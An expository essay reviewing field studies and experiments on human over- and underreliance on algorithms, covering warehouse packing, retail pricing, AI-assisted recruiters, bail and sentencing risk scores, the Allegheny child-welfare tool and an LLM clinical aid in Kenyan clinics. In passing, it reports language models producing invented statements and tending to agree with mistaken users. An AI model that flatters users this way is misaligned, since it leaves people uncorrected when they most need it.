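This may not have been underreliance. The evidence that the algorithm would raise revenue came from a simulation (HKUST, 2023), and changing the products takes extra work. A worker who decides that a few more sales don't justify restocking a machine may be making the better decision for herself and possibly for the company. Workers became more willing to follow the algorithm once it took their own sales forecasts into account, perhaps because the advice improved, or because people prefer advice they have contributed to, as earlier laboratory work on algorithm aversion would suggest.

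Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba get software instructions on which box to use for an order and in what sequence to pack the items. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a packing experiment there in which workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which lengthened packing time. About three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing took about 50% longer when workers switched, according to a presentation by Imdahl. Awkward orders are probably slower to pack in any box, so the switch itself may not account for the whole 50%.

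Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers depart from the instructions. In "information deviations", the worker has information the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. In "complexity deviations", the instruction is hard to carry out. For example, an algorithm that minimizes empty space can produce a plan that is technically correct but awkward for a worker with a queue of orders.

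Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted when workers would switch boxes and adjusted its instructions to match, without retraining the workers. They then randomly assigned orders to the new version or the old one. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The saving could be worth more than $2.6 million a year to Alibaba, according to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020).

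The avoided switches do not seem to explain the whole gain. Even if each switch added 50% to packing time, avoiding 5.7 switches per 100 packages would save only about 2.5%. The rest may have come from workers who had been losing time by following the old instructions. If so, compliance had also been slowing packing, but only the overrides had been visible.

### When employees know more than the algorithm

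Companies let staff override software because staff may know things that are not in the data. Testing this requires an experiment, because managers choose which recommendations to override. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two experiments at Zalando, a European online retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can change them. They measured how the managers' changes affect commercial performance.

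*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) measured how profit changed at a car-parts retailer when merchants could override a data-driven tool. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca list it among the studies that link overrides to worse results. But at another large retailer, according to *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, managers' overrides improved on the software's forecasts when there was little past data or conditions were unusually uncertain. Their overrides did harm when colleagues pressured them or when their incentives differed from the company's.

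Software that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, while a buyer may remember how a similar one sold. For a product with years of steady sales, the software has probably already learned whatever the buyer knows, so her changes to its recommendation are more likely to add noise.

In Ferreira and Cermeño León's (2026) *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Peru's environmental enforcement agency randomly assigned analysts to receive case lists drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases completed on time was 5 percentage points lower for analysts with the algorithm's lists. Managers probably know which analyst suits which case, which may explain the difference. No one in the experiment was overriding advice, and a public agency has different goals from a company. Still, the result is a reason not to assume, as many studies of overrides do,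 that the algorithm's answer is right.

Managers in Amazon's warehouses have been bypassing software that decides staffing, according to *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. Some said the software recommended cutting staff in response to a brief lull in packages. Amazon plans to enforce the software's decisions. The managers' complaints don't prove that their own decisions were better, but enforcement would stop the good overrides along with the bad ones, and Amazon could no longer compare the managers' decisions with the software's to tell which overrides were good.

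### Recruiters who relied on a better aid

The best-known evidence of overreliance in business comes from Dell’Acqua’s *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment that hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job. Some had no AI. The rest had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% version spent less time and effort on each application than those with the 75% version, and were more likely to simply accept its recommendation.

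Dell'Acqua explains this with a model in which a recruiter can either accept the AI's view or find out the truth at a cost, C, where a correct decision is worth 1. She checks only if, after seeing the AI's view, she puts the probability that the candidate is good between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.2 and she is 70% sure the candidate is good, she checks, because accepting is worth 0.7 on average and checking is worth 0.8. If she is 90% sure, she accepts, and she is wrong one time in ten. A more accurate AI makes her sure more often, so she checks less and can end up making more mistakes than she would with a less accurate AI.

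In the model, a recruiter who makes the effort is always assumed to be right. Collins (2024) shows in *Human-AI collaboration*, using figures he calculated from the paper's regression results, that the recruiters in the experiment were far from always right.

| Recruiter's AI | Recruiter's accuracy | Accuracy if she had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | Not applicable |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 75% |
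| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 85% |

Recruiters with the better AI were only one point less accurate than those with the worse one. The difference was narrowly statistically significant on another measure, which combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. Collins doubts that this result would replicate. He also points out that one group read that its AI had performed "very well" and the other that its AI had performed "well", so the wording may have affected the recruiters as much as the AI's accuracy did. He is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

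The larger loss is in the last row. Recruiters with the better AI were 10.6 points less accurate than the AI alone, so they must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, and more if they also caught some of its mistakes. They became less careful and still relied on the AI too little. On Collins's figures, they were about two points more accurate than recruiters with no AI, although Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, a popular book that Collins quotes, that they made worse decisions.

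The more experienced recruiters accounted for the results. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but they did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was always right, because they overrode its correct advice. This differs from the benefit of experience that the mammography experiments would suggest.

This study was a staged task performed by real professionals, although the HBS AI Institute, where Dell'Acqua works, calls it a field experiment. The participants had at least a year's experience in recruitment and were paid their usual hourly rates on a freelance platform, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The task was worded to be credible to them, but the applications came from an international survey of adults' skills, and the recruiters had to judge mathematical ability alone, ignoring everything else they would normally consider. The job lasted an hour. No candidate was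 waiting for a decision, and no recruiter would later learn that someone they had recommended had turned out badly. Because the set-up was artificial, Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for every applicant, which no company in this section did.

### Is underreliance commoner, or easier to see?

People using an aid that is usually right have many more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Suppose a recruiter screens 1,000 applicants with an AI that is right 85% of the time. She rejects 20% of its right recommendations and accepts 60% of its wrong ones. These invented rates would give her an accuracy of 74%, about the same as the recruiters in the experiment.

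| | Accepted | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 850 right recommendations | 680 | 170 |
| 150 wrong recommendations | 90 | 60 |

She is three times as likely to make a mistake when the AI is wrong as when it is right, which a laboratory would report as strong automation bias. Yet she makes nearly twice as many mistakes by overriding correct recommendations as by accepting wrong ones. A company that reviewed her 230 overrides would find that about three-quarters were mistakes and conclude that she should trust the AI more. Her 90 wrong acceptances would be among the 770 cases that the company had no reason to review.

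Underreliance is probably more common than overreliance in companies with accurate tools, if we count mistakes. The field studies do not show whether employees are less likely than laboratory participants to accept a given piece of wrong advice, because none of them measures this. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that a Zara manager who set the recommended price may already have had it in mind, and hospital logs have the same ambiguity. Hoffman and colleagues can trace what happened to people hired against the test's recommendation. But an applicant rated green who leaves after a month may be someone the manager would rightly have rejected without the test, or one of the many workers who leave early.

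The choice of settings also biases the evidence toward cases where people ignore recommendations. Companies invite researchers in when a tool that did well in a trial goes unused, as at Zara. Few managers would pay to study a tool that everyone follows, because it would not look like a problem.

A company can use profit to detect when managers wrongly accept recommendations, as well as when they wrongly override them, but only if it creates a comparison. For a random sample of categories, Zara could ask managers to enter their own price before showing them the software's. Where the two differed, it could apply one at random and compare the revenue. In the other categories, managers would see the recommendation from the start. If they chose the software's price in the kinds of cases where managers' own prices usually earned more, they would be relying on it too much.

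## Do judges and caseworkers defer to risk scores?

Courts can measure the effect of an override less often than companies can. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score, the court will find out whether he returns for trial, but if she jails a defendant despite a low score, the court can't find out how he would have behaved if released.

A risk score is a number that a formula calculates from information in official records, such as a person's age and earlier arrests. American courts use these scores to estimate how likely someone is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and some child-protection agencies use them to estimate how likely a child is to enter foster care.

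### What the experiments predict

Many experiments on pretrial scores use online workers in place of judges. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes one in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, predicted how defendants would behave if released. Sessions averaged 20 to 23 minutes, and participants earned an average bonus of $2.31. In one version, participants saw an algorithm's assessment only when software estimated that it was likely to be more accurate than their own prediction.

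Ben Green and Yiling Chen also tested people with and without a risk score. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), participants with the score were more likely to predict higher risk for black defendants. The same paper notes a different result from Dressel and Farid, who compared people's predictions with an algorithm's and did not find that race influenced people's judgments. None of the participants in either experiment had to live with the consequences of a wrong prediction.

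Vignette studies of public decisions have produced a different result from the studies of students and radiologists. In one, participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. The researchers found no automation bias. A second study replicated this result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow advice from either source when it predicted low performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority.

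These results predict that officials will use a score selectively, when it fits a stereotype, rather than follow it automatically. However, comparing algorithmic advice with expert advice cannot rule out that people defer too much to both, as the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study did.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score brought a recommendation to keep the person out of jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence.

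Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of these cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders just below and just above the cut-off are nearly the same, so a difference in their sentences must come mostly from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were 34% longer.

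The scores changed judges' decisions, but judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion based on their scores, and they seemed to use the scores less as the years passed. Judges gave less time to people with low scores and more to people with high ones, so overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

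Age partly explains the disappointing results. Young people reoffend more, so the formula gives them high scores, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. The scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and full compliance would have raised it by 15. If preventing crime were the only aim of a sentence, these overrides would count as underreliance. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less blame may accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. In the 2024 published version, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that full compliance would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

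The findings on race partly match the experiments. Racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, though the estimates do not rule out a moderate increase in black defendants' sentences. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more lenient with white defendants than with black defendants who had the same high scores.

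### Following advice to avoid blame

In Kentucky, judges could already see whether a formula rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state kept the formula but began recommending that judges not set money bail (a payment required to leave jail) for defendants rated low or moderate. If judges cared only about the prediction, the recommendation should not have changed their bail decisions.

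Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions rose by 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants under a policy that recommended leniency for them. The policy also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation alone, for defendants near the cut-off. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, although the risk level gave judges no new information about them.

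Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from some of the consequences of their mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, whoever designed the recommendation takes some of the blame. Few laboratory participants have such a reason to defer. Where judges defer for this reason, teaching them about automation bias would do little good, since they may have checked the evidence and still want the protection.

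Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. How often defendants missed court or were rearrested changed little. Public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more, whereas accountability made people check automation more in some laboratory studies.

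### A randomised trial with one judge

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a randomised trial of a pretrial score that Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that for 30 months between 2017 and 2019, judges received the score, the Public Safety Assessment, in some cases but not others. It adds up points for nine risk factors, and more than 40 American counties use it.

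The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the trial, reports that when the judge and the score disagreed, the score tended to be harsher. In 20.7% of the cases in one comparison, the judge chose a signature bond although the score pointed to cash bail. A judge who always followed the score would therefore have required cash bail much more often.

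The published analysis covers only one judge. The trial also never used the score alone to decide a case, so estimating how the score would have performed without a judge requires extra assumptions. Data from a newer trial in Utah, which include all the information judges had when they decided, should help. *Triage Score* (2026) uses these data to compare judges alone, judges with the score and the score alone.

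### Do judges' overrides beat the algorithm?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended jailing about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to jail and 12% of its recommendations to release. The recommendations still had an effect, since release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the advice changed from release to detention.

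A lenient judge will see more misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) than a strict one, even if both predict it equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compared her decisions with releasing the 83% with the lowest risk scores. But she will have jailed some of those people, so there is no record of what they would have done if released.

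The researchers filled this gap by comparing judges, who see similar defendants because cases reach them almost at random within a shift. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges who release 80% of the low-scoring group see misconduct from 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see 13%. If that trend continues, a judge who released the whole group would see about 14%. The algorithm would release the whole group, so 14% is its estimated misconduct rate. A judge with the same overall release rate as the algorithm but 16% misconduct has done worse.

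Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They told the researchers that they gave weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on characteristics such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. The better judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but the two groups had similar politics and years of experience. A court would struggle to let only the better judges override the algorithm, because estimates of each judge's performance are too imprecise to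 identify them reliably.

This is strong evidence of underreliance, stronger than the evidence from Virginia, because the law in this city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. But the method cannot detect overreliance, because a judge who copied the algorithm in every case would get the same score as it did, even if she would have spotted some of its mistakes on her own.

### When the scores were wrong

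*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied whether staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, followed wrong advice caused by a software fault.

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county gave its workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool estimates how likely each child is to be removed from home and to be reported again, and converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20. The worker sees the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

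The fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so a family with a history in the system could appear to have none. Staff then saw an incorrect score without knowing it. After the county discovered the fault, the researchers recalculated the scores. Most were equal or close to those staff had seen, but some were far off. A few differences had other causes, such as a change in which adult the records named as the suspected abuser.

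The fault works as a natural experiment because it changed the number on the screen without changing the call or the family. Researchers can compare families with the same displayed score to see whether staff treated wrong scores differently from right ones. They can also compare families with the same corrected score to see whether the displayed number affected what staff did.

De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the law requires the county to investigate. Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the county introduced the tool, but their choices moved closer to its scores. Among families who met the standard for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

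| Families after the tool arrived | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |
| Labelled mandatory, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff were about twice as likely to investigate a family in the 11–15 range if the displayed score was too low. When a family's corrected scores called for a mandatory investigation, staff investigated about equally often whatever scores they saw, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' later decisions suggest that staff had reason for the extra suspicion. In the 11–15 range, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

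This is the opposite of the omission errors in the simulated flights. One reason is that staff had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were still correct. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the tool gave no explanation for its scores. With an explanation, staff might have noticed the fault, or they might have been less likely to look at the records themselves.

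The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, staff investigated families with these scores about as often as families for whom the same score was correct. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of the families who would have received the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 57% of the families who received it by mistake, whose real risk was presumably lower. Some of these families were probably investigated because of the wrong label, though the need for a supervisor's approval may have mattered as much as any belief in the score.

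The fault also did not affect families at random. A wrong zero changed a score only if the true value was not zero, so the families whose scores were too low probably had long histories, which staff could easily recognise as high risk. A score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have produced, but even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child's risk.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl used errors in a similar way in Maryland, where officials had miscalculated the recommended sentences for some offenders. Albright reports that both mistakenly high and mistakenly low recommendations affected sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges sentencing violent offences were more willing to follow recommendations that were mistakenly short than ones that were mistakenly long. Mistakes in official advice can therefore affect decisions, but how much depends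 on whether the advice is too harsh or too lenient.

### A trial that counted injuries

The Allegheny study does not show whether children were safer with the tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this by randomly choosing the reported families for whom child-protection workers could consult a similar score. Their trial had a sample of 4,681 and used Colorado hospital records to measure harm, so the measure does not depend on the agency's own judgments about abuse.

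Teams of about five workers discussed each report and investigated about 30% of them. Teams with the tool could ignore it but consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

The teams also did not investigate more children with high scores. They sent more investigators to children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer to children in better health. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score made it easier to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed.

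Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the hospital result because legal and practical obstacles prevented them from including a group in which the algorithm decided. The trial is also part of a wider research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, though the researchers registered the trial in advance. The trial does not show how workers respond to a wrong score, since no one knew which scores were wrong.

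The study's findings on race go against the prediction that advice strengthens stereotypes. Teams without the score investigated black children with low scores at much higher rates than other children, while teams with the score were less likely to investigate these black children. Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

### Can people oversee public algorithms?

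De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that full automation is risky and that agencies should leave staff free to contradict a score. Green (2021) draws nearly the opposite lesson from research on human oversight. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people cannot do what these policies require. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by lending legitimacy to faulty tools and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. According to a notice from the Ford School, where Green is a professor, overseers also often have many cases and little time (*Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

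The bail study supports Green in one respect. All 62 judges could overrule the algorithm, which would satisfy a policy that requires only a human decision-maker, but about nine in ten made the results worse by overruling it. These judges usually decided from a short written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The Allegheny staff had information from the call and the family's full records. The two findings are compatible if people can correct a score only when they have good information that the score omits or gets wrong, and the time to use it.

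The Allegheny study also covers only one kind of failure, in which the score conflicts with the records. If a score treats a family with a long history as if it had none, a worker who opens the records has a chance of noticing. A model trained on data from decades of unequal policing will produce scores that match the records, because the records contain the same inequality. Checking the records would not help a judge catch that error, and nothing in the Allegheny data suggests that staff could catch it.

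Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works, though he does not propose handing decisions to the algorithm. The public would then review and approve the justification and evidence through a democratic process before adoption. An agency could produce such evidence by running a trial like Grimon and Mills's as a pilot. Testing how staff respond to errors would be harder, since no agency could plant false scores in real reports of child abuse. It could use past reports instead, but staff would not be under the pressure of a real case.

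The two sides disagree less than they seem to about the Allegheny fault. As De-Arteaga and colleagues say, individual workers protected many families from scores that were too low. But disagreeing with the score case by case apparently did not lead the staff to suspect that the software was broken. Finding that out required comparing the stored inputs with the correct ones, which is the agency's job, whoever makes the decision on each call.

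## Does overreliance on generative AI in experiments recur at work?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County had one number to compare with a family's records. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write a few paragraphs that mix sound advice with mistakes and matters of opinion.

The fullest field evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, work a fourth year under supervision and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its patient-record software. The tool sends the officer's notes, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, which replies with comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

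### Advice with no fixed error rate

To judge whether an aid does more good than harm, researchers need q, the share of its advice that is wrong. For written advice, q depends on what counts as wrong. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of AI Consult's replies from July to September 2024. About 1% of the replies departed from local guidelines, 3.4% contained invented or inaccurate statements, and 7.8% included a recommendation the reviewers considered potentially harmful.

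*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's own quality team had earlier rated 99 replies and found none harmful. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. Either the two sets of reviewers had different standards or the replies differed in quality.

The error rate also depends on the user. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) shows that what a clinician types can push a model towards good or bad advice. At Penda, the model read "FGC" in one set of notes as "female genital circumcision" when the officer had meant "fair general condition". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that models also tend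 to agree with their users, which can leave a mistaken user uncorrected when she most needs correcting.

Tasks that look equally hard to a person may not be equally hard for a model. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4, an early model. They worked faster and did better on tasks the model handled well. On a business problem chosen because the model tended to get it wrong, those with access were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working without it.

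Agreement with written advice is also hard to record. An officer may order the test the model suggests but ignore the drug it suggests, so researchers have to compare her notes from before and after the reply and judge how much of the advice she took.

Checking generative AI's output also takes more work than checking an alarm. A pilot who doubts a fire warning can look at another gauge, but a doctor who doubts a paragraph may have to look up each claim in it. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that invented facts appear in models' output in the same confident prose as true ones, and that models cannot reliably express uncertainty, so the wording is a poor guide to which claims need checking. In Dell'Acqua's model of the recruiters, it makes sense to check less when checking takes more effort. If that effort, measured as a share of the value of a correct decision, doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, the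 recruiter checks only when she is between 40% and 60% sure of a candidate, instead of between 20% and 80%.

### Physicians who received wrong answers on purpose

Early experiments with physicians found something closer to underreliance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, compared physicians who could use a language model with physicians who had only conventional references. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it apparently left much of its help unused.

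Unlike that trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) altered the model's answers. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians saw the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

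Physicians who received advice containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, this second difference was 18.3 percentage points.

Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 37 points. Wrong advice would then have misled physicians in about 40% of the cases they would otherwise have got right (f ≈ 0.4). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, f was nearly 0.6 among those who did. Both figures are upper estimates, because the comparison group had the model's real advice and would probably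 have done worse without it.

Participants in the trial showed the bias despite 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the bias.

A larger experiment found a similar effect. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, describes a 2026 preprint, not yet peer-reviewed, in which 225 physicians read neurological intensive care cases with AI advice attached. Physicians made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when the researchers had steered the advice towards such a choice, compared with 2.0% when the advice was sound. Only two of the 225 detected the manipulation.

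Physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions, which means many of them rejected the bad advice without suspecting that anyone had tampered with it. Staff in Allegheny County similarly corrected wrong scores without discovering the software fault. The 49.4% figure is probably near the worst case, because researchers who set out to mislead can choose decisions in which a harmful option sounds reasonable, while a model's ordinary mistakes include some that any physician would notice.

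Doctors may also use these models differently at work. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee general practitioners in Germany described working out their own diagnosis first and then asking the model to challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." These are self-reports, and in the mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, reading the images before seeing the AI's advice gave radiologists little protection against overreliance.

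### Harmful advice in Nairobi's clinics

The first version of AI Consult ran only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in 46.8% of visits during the three months that Agweyu and colleagues studied, and they may have used it more often for difficult patients.

The reviewers found that officers had adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) in their final notes, 25 fully and 42 partly. In one case, the officer prescribed an antibiotic that the patient should not have had. The officers' first notes raised a safety concern in 547 visits, and the tool's advice reduced the risk in only 118 of them (22%). Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance.

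This resembles the experimental findings, but the two percentages measure different things. An officer has to change her notes to benefit from a correction, but she can be counted as adopting harmful advice without changing anything, because the model's feedback sometimes agreed with a mistake already in her notes. When the researchers reviewed the cases flagged as major safety concerns, they found most involved existing mistakes of this kind.

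An officer who closed the reply without reading it would therefore count as rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits. If every harmful recommendation had endorsed a mistake already in the notes, and officers had ignored those replies as often as the rest, at least 62% of the harmful recommendations would have appeared in the final notes. The actual figure was 58%, so inattention could explain the whole pattern even if the replies persuaded no officer.

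That is the extreme case, and some officers did follow new bad advice, as with the antibiotic. The second look also covered only the 37 major concerns, ten of which came from a single reviewer. The researchers have both versions of the notes, so they could count how many of the 67 mistakes first appeared after the officer clicked the button, since only those can be overreliance.

Even if all 67 were, the officers gained more than they lost, since the tool helped to reduce a risk in 118 visits. Follow-up found that none of the harmful recommendations had injured a patient. That rules out frequent injury, but the cases were too few, and most of them too minor, to rule out a rare serious one.

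### A warning that officers learned to clear

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs whenever an officer finishes a section of the notes. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice she can choose to open. A red alert covers the screen until she acknowledges it, but she can keep her original decision.

Penda randomly gave this version to half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software produced the same alerts but did not display them. Hospitals rarely run an aid silently like this, but doing so let Penda measure how often officers would have resolved a red alert without seeing it.

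In the first month, officers who saw the red alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than officers who did not see them. Penda's reviewers judged the alerts generally good, so the officers were underrelying on them. The company responded with coaching and examples of useful alerts, and told each officer where she ranked among her colleagues by rate of unresolved alerts. The rate then fell substantially.

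Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians rate notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about 5.5 and 7 fewer per 100 visits. Safety reports contained no case of harm caused by its advice. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients seen by officers without the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

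Ranking officers by unresolved alerts gives them a reason to clear alerts even when they think the software is wrong. Some of the improvement may also be in the notes more than in the care. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the visits and found 22% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool, while physicians found 13% fewer, possibly because officers had learned to write notes that such models rate highly. The physicians still found a real difference, but they too were judging what officers had written. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who rated the notes.

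### The randomised trial

A team that again included Penda staff then tested whether the automatic version affected patients' recovery. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without this version between April and July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients.

Michigan Public (2026) interviewed one of the officers, Njeri, who had heard a whoosh in an infant's chest. The tool prompted her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If she is right, the tool led to a correct referral she would not otherwise have made, though nobody can observe what she would have done without it.

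Across the trial, reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool (adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71), but patients did not clearly do better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with an uncertainty range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other.

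The plausible effect ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so any overreliance the tool caused is unlikely to have produced a large net increase in treatment failures. The trial was too small to support the same conclusion about rare, severe harms. Its 33 serious events included six deaths, and an independent review linked none of them to the tool.

The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They considered 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

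| Officer's response to the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed it fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

Officers ignored less than a quarter of the alerts, while doctors in the Seoul audit overrode more than 90% of the drug alerts. Alert quality may explain much of the difference, since reviewers found only 7% of the Seoul alerts relevant.

Even so, the Kenyan reviewers judged 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. Officers rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses they had followed the advice to some extent. A log that recorded only "accepted" or "overridden" would have missed most of the 716. Some of the reviewers' judgments may be too harsh, because officers may have known, but not recorded, that a patient could not afford a test or would refuse it. But 918 of the alerts were sound, so most of the unjustified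 responses must have been underreliance.

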